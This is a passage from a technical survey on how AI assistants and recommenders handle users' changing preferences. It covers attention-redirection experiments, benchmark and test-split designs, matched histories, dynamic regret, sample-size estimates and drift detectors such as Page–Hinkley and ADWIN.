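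They compared this with a written reminder of the current value just before the question. β varied with the dialogue for the first five models below and was fixed for the last two.

| Model | Accuracy without help | With redirected attention | With a written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
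| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

Redirecting attention left at least 98% of the already correct answers correct. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy in every model, and redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that attention to these values affects the answer in all four model families, though the effect in Qwen2.5-14B was very small.

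The method has serious limits as a repair. A program first has to find the current value, and it could then answer the question itself. The program relies on the benchmark's fixed phrases and treats every "still thinking about" remark as irrelevant, which imposes the researchers' reading on the disputed dialogues. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, unlike the written reminder, which worked better for four of the seven models.

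### How the answer format changes the errors

*When Context Changes* also shows that the old-value rate depends heavily on how a test collects answers. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B answer 783 questions about changing preferences twice, once in its own words and once by choosing from a list. The questions came from ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues that *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* introduced to test whether models disregard outdated information.

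| Answer format | Accuracy | Old-value rate |
|---|---|---|
| Free reply | 69.3% | 82.1% |
| Multiple choice | 70.9% | 29.4% |

Accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, but old preferences made up most of the errors in free replies and fewer than a third in multiple choice. Multiple choice offers wrong answers that the model might never have produced itself, and the model can choose one of these instead of the old preference. GPT-4o classified most of the free replies, so the 82.1% is approximate. Even if 20 of its 577 classifications were wrong, the rate would be at least 73.8%.

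HorizonBench also uses multiple choice, so its old-value rate may understate how often assistants fall back on old preferences in ordinary conversation. One small model's results on another benchmark aren't enough to estimate by how much.

### State inertia and contextual inertia

Two other studies use the word "inertia" for related problems. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) describes models that give too much attention to what the user said earlier and too little to what the user wants now. Liao argues that because attention shares must add up to one, a recent update receives a smaller share as the conversation grows. Liao supports this argument with theory and the results of a repair, not with measurements of individual attention heads like those in CICM.

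The repair combines preference training that gives recent turns more weight with a penalty on attention to older turns. In its basic form, the penalty lowers the score of a turn 16 turns back by 1, which reduces its weight to 37% of what it would otherwise be. The system's standing instructions are exempt. When the penalty was adjusted to each message, an AI judge preferred the repaired model's replies to the original's 59% of the time for Phi-3.5-mini and 57% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Phi, neither the training nor the penalty alone reached 50%. These figures measure overall preference, not how many old-value errors the repair removed.

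Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, study how models stick to their earlier answers. In one test, a user poses a maths problem with wrong numbers and then corrects them one at a time. The model's final answer usually closely resembled its previous one, whether or not the previous one was sound. GPT-4o classified the errors and attributed 70% to 90% of them to the model's earlier responses. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents, which attend strongly to their past responses and tend to imitate them.

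Deleting a user's old preference from an assistant's memory would address state inertia, but the assistant could still copy its earlier recommendations, which would remain in the conversation. Minitaur had a similar problem in the bandit task, where its own past choices filled the history.

Chen and colleagues reduced contextual inertia by rewarding a model for answers that it would also be likely to give if it had received all the correct information at once. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on corrected maths problems rose from 58.5% to 64.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 62.0%, and with Qwen2.5-7B it scored slightly higher than the new method (83.6% against 82.2%). Most of the gain therefore came from training on conversations that contain corrections.

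### Stated and inferred changes

In nearly all these experiments, the text states the new value, so researchers can probe for it and direct the model's attention to it. In some HorizonBench histories, the only sign of the change is a life event, so the right answer appears nowhere in the text. An error there may mean that the model never inferred the new preference, and redirecting attention to a stated value could not fix that.

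One small CICM test comes closer to this situation. Some operations in its logs took effect only if a later line confirmed them, so the model had to connect two distant lines. Opus 4.8 was right on 12 of 17 such logs, compared with 16 of 17 when the log showed each effect where it happened. The difference could easily be due to chance. The rules for connecting the lines were also explicit, which they never are for a change in someone's life.

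Liao's main example also requires an inference. When a user who loves spicy food mentions a stomach ache, the assistant should stop suggesting curry. But the adaptive version of the repair penalises old turns more strongly when the new message resembles an earlier one, as "I don't love spicy food" resembles "I love spicy food". A remark about a stomach ache has little in common with either, so it would probably not trigger the stronger penalty. Repeating or refining an old preference might trigger it by mistake, and Liao acknowledges that the assistant could then disregard information that is still valid.

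## Test designs that separate adaptation from overfitting to past preferences

Suppose two assistants take the same test of what their users want now. Model A answers 90% of unchanged items correctly and 20% of changed ones. Model B answers 82% and 70%. Their totals depend on how many of the items concern a changed preference:

| Share of changed items | Model A, total | Model B, total |
|---|---|---|
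| 0% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| 15% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| 40% | 62.0% | 77.2% |

When 15% of cases involve changed preferences, the total scores are nearly equal, and below about 14% Model A is ahead. A developer who looked only at the total could easily choose Model A, which is wrong four times out of five once a user's preferences have changed. The difference is clear from the changed-unchanged gap, which is −70 points for Model A and −12 for Model B.

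Model A itself hasn't changed, but its fall from 79.5% to 62.0% would look like a sudden breakdown. Its total score drops by 0.7 points for every extra 1% of changed items, and that share grows between tests. In the survey by Li and colleagues, about 8% of the repeated ratings moved by three points or more within two weeks. If 8% of preferences changed every two weeks and none changed back, 15% would be out of date after four weeks and 39% after twelve. A team that tested Model A at both times would find a loss of about 17 points and might mistakenly blame its latest software update.

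The gap can mislead too. A model that guesses every answer has a gap of zero. A large gap may arise because changed items are harder, or because the system never found the new evidence. Researchers use several designs to rule out such explanations, and one design can often make up for another's weakness.

### Training on earlier data, testing on later data

A random split assigns each recorded choice randomly to the training or test set. If someone switched from coffee to tea in June, some of her tea orders from July end up in the training data. The model can then predict her other tea orders without adapting to the switch. A time-based split avoids this by training on data from before a cut-off date and testing on later data.

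Recommender research mostly uses test splits that respect the order of events for each user but not across users. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 papers on recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. Of these, 77.3% held back each user's last choice for testing and trained on the rest, a method called leave-one-out. If one person's last purchase was in 2015 and another's was in 2020, the model can learn from purchases the second person made after 2015 before it predicts the first person's last purchase.

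Gusak and colleagues trained three recommenders with many settings on eight datasets and ranked the results under several splits. The reference split used a single cut-off date, after which the model predicted each of a user's choices from everything the user had done before it. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leave-one-out had an average τ of 0.71 with the reference, so it reversed about one pair in seven. Testing only on each user's last choice after the cut-off gave 0.83, and testing on a random choice after the cut-off gave 0.91. But when the researchers compared only the best version of each recommender, leave-one-out gave nearly the same order as the reference.

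A cut-off date alone doesn't make a test realistic. Testing on each user's first choice after the cut-off gave a τ of only 0.62. In a dataset of beauty products, that choice typically came 100 days after the user's previous one, compared with two days for the reference. Papers also describe their splits loosely. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers and found that splits with similar names can involve different experimental conditions.

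Model rankings also depend on how the test data is chosen when models predict from tables of business records. *TabReD* (2024) split the same data by time and at random, keeping the sizes equal. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on later data than on randomly chosen data. TabR, which predicts from similar past records, looked better under random splits, where it beat XGBoost on a weather dataset. The paper suggests that gradual change makes old records less useful for this kind of model. An assistant that searches a user's history for similar requests may have the same problem.

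### What a time-based split leaves open

Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark, trains models on data from before a cut-off year and tests them on data from after it, using dated collections such as a century of American yearbook portraits. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports that performance in Wild-Time fell by roughly 20% on classifying research papers, and that methods designed for changing data did little to reduce the loss. A single cut-off gives only one score for all later data. Holzinger and Colletti instead train a version of the model on all data up to each of many dates and test every version on every period, which shows how fast accuracy declines as the time between training and test data grows.

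In the task of telling male from female students in yearbook portraits, the best image networks scored about 93% on the period they were trained through and 79% on later years. A simple network lost half as much, falling from 69% to 62%, but was still less accurate on average. The image networks lost their lead only in the most distant years. For product reviews written long enough after the training period, the ranking reversed. On research papers, all the types of network trained on the data lost about the same amount of accuracy. A small drop in accuracy, or a small gap between changed and unchanged items, therefore counts in a model's favor only if the model also does well on unchanged items.

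Change does not always alter how models rank. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that all nine models it tested did worse on shifted data, but that performance on ordinary data was still related to performance on shifted data, as in older models.

It also matters whether the test data comes from before or after the training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models best predict text from years close to their training data, and that their predictions worsen faster for later years than for earlier ones. Testing a model on text older than its training data would therefore understate how quickly it becomes outdated.

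The right split also depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same payment records. A random split suits Alice, who is looking for fraud among past payments, but Bob needs a time-based split because he wants to stop fraud in new ones. A human-intent model that will serve people who aren't in its training data needs a split that puts all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set. On two datasets that called for this grouping, rankings from random splits agreed only loosely with those from grouped splits (τ of 0.49 and 0.60).

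A time-based split can make a model look worse. Developers usually set aside some data for validation, where they choose between versions of a model before the final test. If they set aside the newest data, the model never learns from it. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's test data but chose the validation data at random. Performance improved, most of all for models that search past records, and the ranking of methods changed. The effect varies, though, as *Beyond IID* found little change in rankings from a similar switch. A simple precaution is to retrain on all the data from before the cut-off after validation. When Gusak and colleagues did this, one recommender's score on beauty products rose from 0.022 to 0.040.

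Even a good time-based split doesn't isolate preference drift, because the later period also brings new products, seasons and users. And if an assistant reads the user's history, the split makes only its trained weights outdated, since the history stays current. A test of how the assistant handles outdated history needs a preference change within that history.

### Matched histories

People may change their minds mostly about subtle matters, which would make questions about changed preferences harder regardless of what the model remembers. A tester can rule out this explanation by writing two versions of a user's history that differ only in whether the preference changes, then asking the same question after each. For example, the user might order coffee throughout one version and switch to tea halfway through the other.

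A model that keeps relying on old evidence gets only the first version right, while one that suggests tea to everybody gets only the second right. The tester can count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, which random guessing among five options achieves 4% of the time. Reversing the drinks in half the pairs also keeps a model from scoring higher just because coffee is more popular.

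*Where and What* (2026), a study of shopping assistants, uses a looser version of this design. Its test set has equal numbers of dialogues with and without a change of scene, so a model that ignores changes can't score well just because changes are rare. But the two halves contain different dialogues, so one half may be harder than the other.

Adding a life change to a user's history also adds text, which may distract the model. The unchanged version therefore needs a neutral event described at similar length, such as repainting the kitchen in place of a medical diagnosis. Testers need some knowledge of people to choose this event, because a tester who wrongly assumes that a new job doesn't affect what advice someone wants will mark correct answers as wrong. The tester also has to remove later remarks that fit only one version, such as thanks for a coffee recommendation if the diagnosis means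 the user can no longer drink coffee.

### Old preferences among the answers

Matched histories show that a model fails after a preference changes, but not whether it falls back on the old preference. A test can check this directly by including the old preference among the possible answers, as HorizonBench does.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to other mistakes. Its benchmark has 2,939 generated multi-session conversations in which preferences change at known points. At each turn the model chooses among four replies. Two are acceptable, and each of the other two shows a particular fault, such as personalising too much or assuming more about the user than the evidence supports. The model's choices show a tester which mistakes it tends to make.

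A fair baseline for the old-value rate is how often the same model picks the old preference without any history. Suppose 40 of 100 wrong answers match the old preference with the history and 35 of 100 match without it. The excess is then 5. Assuming an even spread over four wrong options would set the baseline at 25 and overstate the excess as 15. The rate also depends on the answer format, so a test should include both free replies and multiple choice.

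### Removing the history, or most of it

A model may answer correctly only because it knows what people in general want. *CAPTURE*, which compared memory systems for personal assistants, also tested them on HorizonBench. On belief revision, a system with no memory of the user scored 0.42, more than half of the best system's 0.79.

Comparing results with and without the history shows what the history contributes. Consider a model with these results:

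| | Unchanged items | Changed items |
|---|---|---|
| With history | 80% | 45% |
| Without history | 50% | 55% |
| Contribution of history | +30 points | −10 points |

The gap of −35 points would not have revealed that the model served changed users worse than if it had known nothing about them.

HorizonBench discards every question that a model can answer without the user's history. This removes the cases in which general knowledge and the user's changed preference lead to the same answer. A test can instead keep those questions and report the model's score without the history.

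Li and colleagues also tested models with only the relevant conversations, and then with the current preference stated outright as well. Comparing these scores with the score on the full history helps to show where a model fails. For example, a model that scored 40% with the full history, 60% with only the relevant conversations and 85% with the preference also stated would lose about 20 points from failing to find the relevant conversations, 25 from failing to infer the preference, and 15 from choosing the wrong reply even when given the preference. This breakdown is approximate, because irrelevant conversations may also make the model's reasoning worse.

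Shortening the history gives the model a hint. If only two conversations remain, one about wanting comfort and one about a fire, the model can guess that they are connected. Adding a few irrelevant conversations of similar length weakens the hint while keeping the relevant ones easy to find.

### Changing the order of the evidence

Reversing the two halves of a user's history tests whether a model just adds up the evidence and ignores its order, as the fixed-goal model does. If the user switched from coffee to tea, reversing the halves changes the correct answer from tea to coffee, so a model that gives the same answer for both histories must be wrong on one of them.

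As with the shuffled rounds in the flight experiments, the average can stay the same even when many answers change, so the tester has to compare the answers for each history separately.

It is best to reorder whole conversations, since shuffling single messages puts some replies before their questions. If each conversation keeps its original date, the right answer stays the same, and a model that relies on position instead of date will get it wrong. This matters because memory systems often return entries by relevance rather than in chronological order.

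A model can pass these tests without adapting well. If it always repeats the latest preference it has read, it will pass every test in which a preference reverses, but it will also change its estimate when the user is only joking.

### Noise and changes of context

*CAPTURE* presents a benchmark in which each simulated user has one conversation in each of five tracks. In the stationary track, the preference never changes, so any revision is a false update. The drift track contains genuine changes, while a separate noise track contains misleading input such as jokes, sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints. The other two tracks cover conflicts with safety rules and attempts to plant false memories.

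The test set has 96 users. The table gives results for some of the systems, where adherence is the share of genuine changes that the replies followed:

| System | Lag after a change | Adherence | False updates on the noise track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 2.8 | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Full history | 4.9 | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Static summary | 7.2 | 62.8% | 25.4% |
| Memory that replaces contradicted entries | 4.0 | 81.5% | 24.1% |
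| Transformer trained on labelled changes | 3.6 | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| The paper's own system | 3.4 | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Recency-based memory would rank first in a test with only the drift track, but its speed also led it to store 41.2% of the noise-track claims it should have disregarded. The static summary made fewer false updates but took more than twice as long to recover.

A slower system is not always more cautious, though. The memory that replaces contradicted entries was faster than the static summary and made slightly fewer false updates. The two systems at the bottom of the table improved on both by learning from labelled examples of genuine and apparent changes. They can also hold back a claim until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. A system has to trade speed against false updates only once it uses its evidence well.

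Small differences in the table mean little. The test set contains 132 genuine changes, so the 2.2-point difference in adherence between recency-based memory and the paper's own system amounts to about three changes. Their difference in lag was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The change comes between turns 5 and 12 of a conversation that lasts 12 to 20 turns, so some conversations end before a slow system has had time to recover. The average lag therefore depends on how the tester counts those conversations.

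The false-update figures cover only the noise track, and they count claims that entered active memory, even though those claims may not affect any reply. People also disagree about what counts as noise. When three annotators sorted conversations into tracks, their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reasonable person might therefore have made some of the supposed false updates.

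Tests need separate items for preferences that vary by context. Someone may want short answers in daily team meetings and long ones in design reviews. When she asks for brevity in a meeting, the assistant should record that preference for meetings and keep her preference for long answers in design reviews. The paper's own system did this in 71% of such cases, compared with 4% for the memory that replaces contradicted entries. Without these items, replacing entries would look like successful adaptation.

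Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Profiles*, built S2Pref, a dataset of about 10,000 entries, around this distinction. Each entry is based on a dialogue that implies either a stable preference, which holds in any context, or a situational one, which depends on the context. Three tasks test whether a model prioritizes signals from the context, resolves ambiguity on its own initiative and infers preferences efficiently. A situational preference can conflict with a stable one without either being out of date, so a model that treats every conflict as a change should do badly. But the labels don't record when a preference began or ended, so a model could classify every entry correctly and still act on a stable preference that its user gave up a year ago.

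### New kinds of change and new sources of data

A model trained on generated examples of change may learn the generator's patterns, such as marking each change with a dramatic life event. To guard against this, *CAPTURE* used two language models to write its training and development conversations and a third to write the test, which had different users, topics and phrasing.

A harder version also held back entire patterns of drift and types of attack. The system's win rate against an unpersonalised assistant fell from 72.3% to 67.1% with one of the two models that wrote the replies, and from 70.7% to 65.2% with the other. A 50% win rate would mean no advantage, so the system lost about a quarter of its advantage. The test changed the drift and the attacks together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from unfamiliar drift.

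Testing with several kinds of preference change can distinguish systems that otherwise look equal. In one paper, recency-based memory did exactly as well as the paper's own system after abrupt changes, but it did worse when the change was gradual and worse still when an earlier preference returned. Many benchmarks contain only abrupt changes and would miss this difference.

The people in a test can also be too similar to those in the training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple one-layer transformer which infers someone's preferences from pairwise choices can remain biased however many choices it receives. The model averages over a person's choices and converts the average into an estimate of her preferences, using a fixed linear rule learned from the people in its training data. But the average levels off as preferences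 get stronger, so no linear rule can be accurate for everyone.

The problem appears even with a single feature that always favours one option or the other by the same amount. If θ is the strength of someone's preference for that feature, she chooses the option it favours with probability σ(θ). Counting each such choice as +1 and each other choice as −1, the average over her choices approaches tanh(θ/2). For θ = 1 the average is 0.46, so a rule fitted to people with that preference estimates θ by multiplying the average by 2.16. For someone with θ = 4 the average is 0.96, and multiplying by 2.16 gives an estimate of only 2.09. The model then predicts that she will choose the favoured option 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%, and observing more of her choices would not correct the error.

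A test on new people with θ near 1 would never reveal the error. Sun and colleagues found that adding response times, which indicate how strong a preference is, removes the bias. Their proof concerns a far simpler model than a current assistant, but it implies that tests in general should include some users who want things that hardly anyone in the training data wanted.

A new generator is only a partial safeguard, because language models learn from similar text and may depict changes in people's preferences in similar ways. A drop in accuracy may also reflect unfamiliar wording. Checking whether the generated changes resemble real ones requires histories from real people.

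### Comparison with an oracle

Accuracy may fall after a change because the new situation is harder for everyone. To allow for this, researchers can compare a model with an oracle that always knows the current preference. If u_t(a) is the value of response a to the user at time t, a*_t is the best response for her current preference and a_t is the model's response, then

dynamic regret = Σ_t [u_t(a*_t) − u_t(a_t)]

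If the available responses get worse, the oracle's score falls too, and the model's regret need not rise.

Static regret instead compares the model with the best single response for the whole period. Suppose a user wants coffee for 50 orders and tea for the next 50, and each correct suggestion is worth one point. A model that always suggests coffee earns 50 points. Its static regret is zero because no single drink would have earned more, but its dynamic regret is 50 because switching to tea when the user did would have earned 100.

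*CAPTURE* reports an average regret per turn after a change of 0.44 without personalisation, 0.39 for the static summary, 0.30 for recency-based memory and 0.27 for the paper's own system. A version given the user's true state had a regret of 0.08, because it sometimes ranked the candidate replies wrongly. Better memory could therefore remove at most 0.36 of the 0.44. The static summary removed 14% of that 0.36, recency-based memory 39% and the paper's own system 47%.

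The calculation requires knowing the true preference and the value of every response, which researchers normally know only in simulations. *CAPTURE* estimates the values with a reward model and treats the best safe reply in a fixed set of 32 as the optimum, so it would miss a better reply outside that set.

An oracle is also given each change before the user has shown any sign of it, so even an ideal model will have some regret. It is also useful to compare the system with a model that is given the rate at which preferences change but must infer each change from the evidence. In the mug example, such a model's answer changed only after two steps towards the book. A system that also needs two steps has no room to improve in how quickly it adapts, although an oracle would have been right from the start.

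A total also doesn't show when the losses occur. Ten bad replies immediately after a change can add up to the same regret as one bad reply in every ten for months. Run and Ding therefore recommend reporting dynamic regret together with performance over the whole period, recovery after each change and sensitivity to outdated context.

### A compact protocol

The following conditions combine these designs in one test. Before any preference changes, the tester asks the model about each one and excludes those it hasn't learned, since they can't show whether it relies on past preferences.

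| Condition | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Matched histories with a change and with a neutral event | Whether the change itself causes the error |
| The same questions without any history | How much the model owes to general knowledge |
| Relevant conversations plus a few irrelevant ones | Whether the model fails to find the evidence |
| The current preference stated outright | Whether it fails to choose a suitable reply |
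| The two halves of the history reversed | Whether it takes account of order |
| Jokes, mistakes and one-off requests | Whether it makes false updates |
| A held-out shape of drift and a new source of text | Whether it has learned the habits of its training data |

The main measures are accuracy on changed and unchanged items, the share of matched pairs with both answers right, the old-value rate with and without history, and the false-update rate. If the test continues for several turns after the change, researchers can also measure recovery lag, and should report the share of cases that never recover separately. They can measure dynamic regret when the value of each response is known. If the test also uses a time-based split, they should state the cut-off date and which later choices are scored.

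#### How many items are enough

The number of items a test needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 75% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 330 unchanged and 330 changed items. A gap between 28% and 25%, similar to the average one in HorizonBench, requires about 3,400 of each. Matched histories require fewer items. If a model gets exactly one of the two versions right in 30% of pairs, about 230 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

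These figures assume that the items are independent, which they are not if several come from the same user. With ten questions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the tester needs 1.9 times as many items, or about 630 of each kind in the first example. Adding users helps more than adding questions for the same users. The uncertainty estimates should also account for this correlation. *CAPTURE* does so by resampling whole users for most of its confidence intervals.

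The old-value rate is calculated only from wrong answers, so more accurate models need longer tests. Distinguishing a rate of 35% from a baseline of 25% takes about 160 errors. Model A, which gets 80% of changed items wrong, would produce that many in about 200 items, while Model B would need more than 500. Ruling out false updates also takes many trials. A model that makes none in 60 independent trials could still have a true rate as high as 5%.

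#### Reading the results

| Diagnosis | Unchanged items | Changed items, full history | Changed items, relevant conversations | Jokes and one-off requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the past | High accuracy | Low accuracy, with many old-value errors | Still low, with many old-value errors | Few false updates |
| Poor retrieval | Depends on which evidence the system finds | Low accuracy | Much higher accuracy | Varies |
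| Overreaction | Lower accuracy, especially after stray remarks | High accuracy | High accuracy | Many false updates |
| Real adaptation | High accuracy | Nearly as high as on unchanged items | Similar to the full history | Few false updates |

The old-value rate alone cannot separate overfitting from poor retrieval, because a search that finds the old statement but misses the new one also produces old-value errors. Only the condition with the relevant conversations can distinguish the two. A model that relies on what people in general want fits none of these rows. It gives much the same answers with and without the history.

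Model A's scores of 90% and 20% could come from either overfitting or poor retrieval. If its accuracy on changed items rose to 75% when it was given only the relevant conversations, its developers should improve the search. If accuracy stayed near 20% and most errors matched the old preference, they would have to change how the model uses evidence.

Model B needs checking as well. It scores 8 points lower than Model A on unchanged items, possibly because it revises its estimate of a user's preferences after stray remarks. If its results on the jokes and one-off requests confirm this, making it update a little more slowly could recover some of those points, but it would also take longer to adapt when a user's preferences really do change.

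## Detecting outdated preferences in a system in use

The tests above require knowing what each user wants at every point, which nobody knows once a system is in use. According to *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025), developers of recommenders typically don't know whether, when or how much behaviour in their data has changed. They have only indirect signals, such as users rejecting suggestions, correcting replies or no longer coming back.

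### Counting rejected suggestions

The simplest detectors watch a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises. The Page–Hinkley test, which dates from 1954, does this by accumulating evidence. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, analyse a version that updates a score S after every prediction:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − p₀ − δ)

Here e_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the usual error rate, and δ is a tolerance for small increases. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold λ. At the usual error rate, S tends to fall back to zero. If the error rate jumps by Δe, S rises by Δe − δ per prediction on average, so the alarm sounds after about λ/(Δe − δ) predictions.

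Suppose an assistant makes one suggestion a day and its user normally rejects 20% of them. With δ = 0.05, each rejection adds 0.75 to S and each acceptance subtracts 0.25. Her tastes then change, and she starts rejecting 60%. With λ = 3, the first days after the change might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
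| S | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

The alarm sounds on day eight. But any four rejections in a row would also trigger it, even if the user was just having a bad week. A higher threshold makes such false alarms rarer:

| Threshold λ | Average delay after the change | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 days | 125 days |
| 5 | 14 days | 555 days |
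| 8 | 23 days | about 3,600 days |

The detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially, so a designer who can wait two more weeks to detect a change will get far fewer false alarms. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the user had started rejecting only 40% of suggestions, the delay at λ = 3 would have been about twice as long.

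Standard settings suit much larger streams of data. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets λ to 50 and δ to 0.005 by default. At those values, the formula gives a delay of about 127 days for the user in the example.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, the other common detector. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and looks for a point that splits it into two parts whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If it finds one, it drops the older part. The designer doesn't have to choose the window's length, and Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. But the number of observations ADWIN needs grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a change half as large can take four times as long to detect.

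Benchmark results conflict on whether ADWIN or Page–Hinkley is the better detector. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), ADWIN identified true changes most often, while Page–Hinkley raised fewer false alarms and reacted more slowly. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that ADWIN at its default settings missed 60% of the changes in one kind of simulated stream, while Page–Hinkley missed 5%. But when Oda raised Page–Hinkley's threshold until it gave no false alarms on unchanging data, the detector missed every change in that kind of stream. Developers therefore have to tune a detector on data like their own.

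An alarm also doesn't show why errors rose. In Oda's tests, the error-based detectors raised alarms even when only the inputs had changed, as when a user starts asking about tax instead of travel. Retraining after such an alarm used 2,000 correct answers, which someone has to supply, and raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Oda's own detector checks separately whether the inputs and the rule linking inputs to answers have changed. It classified every simulated change correctly, but only after 500 to 1,650 observations. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on detectors mostly addresses whether a change occurred, not what to do next.

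#### When errors are hard to see

A detector that counts errors misses those that nobody reports. When Oda delayed the correct answers by 1,000 observations, detection of changed rules came exactly 1,000 observations later. Cerqueira and colleagues consider monitoring errors impractical when the correct answers arrive very late. The alternative is to monitor the model's inputs or predictions and assume that a change in them signals worse performance.

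*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) instead uses the model's own uncertainty as input to detectors. This is risky for a human-intent model because it may stay confident after a person's preferences change, as the fixed-goal model did in the mug example.

A detector can also miss a change because the model adapts to it quickly. Minato and colleagues attached a detector to an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keep learning as data arrives. At one threshold, the detector missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points and 96% of those that raised it by 50. The forest adapted sooner to the larger changes, so errors fell before the detector had enough evidence to raise an alarm. As with the short-window method of Hughes and colleagues, these misses matter only if the system waits for an alarm before it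 acts.

### Changes that averages hide

Many operators track a single error rate for all users, but that rate may hardly change when only a few users' preferences do. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, simulated loan decisions and changed the correct answers for one subgroup. When the subgroup made up 2% of the data, the model's accuracy on that subgroup fell to zero, but its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The four drift detectors they tested were nearly perfect once the subgroup reached about 10% of the data, but none was satisfactory for much smaller subgroups.

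Opposite changes by different users can also cancel out in the total. Monitoring each user separately avoids both problems but produces many false alarms. If a million users each get one suggestion a day, and each has a detector with λ = 3 that raises one false alarm per 125 days, there will be about 8,000 false alarms a day. If each user's taste has a 0.005 probability of changing each day, roughly the rate suggested by the survey by Li and colleagues, about 5,000 users will change each day. Even if the detectors catch all of them, about 60% of alarms will be false. Raising λ to 5 cuts that share to about a quarter.

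Operators can also monitor groups of similar users, which provide more data than a single user and can reveal changes that totals across all users hide. *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention* (2025) found in nationwide library loan records that the popularity of items drifted faster among women and among people aged 65 and over. A recommender that updates on the same schedule for everyone would therefore tend to be more out of date for those groups. The study measured popularity, so it doesn't show how often any one reader's taste changed.

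### Comparing recent choices with the full history

Developers can also fit one model to a person's whole history and another to only her recent choices. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes a method called paired learners, in which the system replaces the long-history model if it often fails on cases that the recent model gets right. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes that replacing the model this way handles gradual change poorly, because the system discards everything outside the recent window.

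Short windows are also noisy. Suppose someone has ordered coffee 70% of the time over several years but only 10 times in her last 20 orders. If her taste hasn't changed, the chance of 10 or fewer coffees in 20 orders is 4.8%. Among a million users with the same unchanged taste, about 48,000 would show a drop at least this large in any given 20 orders. A fall to 50% over 200 orders would almost never happen by chance, but those orders take ten times as long to collect.

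Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, give a rule for choosing between a model fitted to a long history and one fitted only to recent data. They compare the two models' losses on the recent data and keep the long-history model unless its loss is higher by more than a threshold. The recent model has an advantage because it was fitted to the same data used for the comparison, so the threshold has to exceed the difference that noise alone would produce. In one class of problems, they set the threshold roughly in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of recent observations.

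The full method tries windows of every length and uses the longest one that passes this test against all shorter ones. Huang and Wang applied it to nurse staffing, using records of emergency visits in New York City. Relying on data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using only the previous week, and their method cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with various alternatives. One person's choices provide far less data than a city's hospital visits, so the test would often keep an outdated model because it could not distinguish a real change from chance.

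The best window of recent data depends on how fast preferences change. If a preference drifts by at most Δ per step, a window of k steps has a sampling error of about 1/√k and an error from outdated data of up to about kΔ. These are equal when k is about Δ^(−2/3). *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) gives this as the optimal window, with an error proportional to Δ^(1/3). If someone's preferences drift eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error is twice as large, so even with the best window, an assistant is less accurate for people who change quickly.

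*PaperFlow* (2026), a recommender of research papers, measures how far each reader's recent topics depart from their long-term ones and moves the reader between four states: stable, observing, shifting and recovered. A single click can't change a reader's state, and the system limits how much each topic's weight can change in one round.

### When the model stops explaining a person's behaviour

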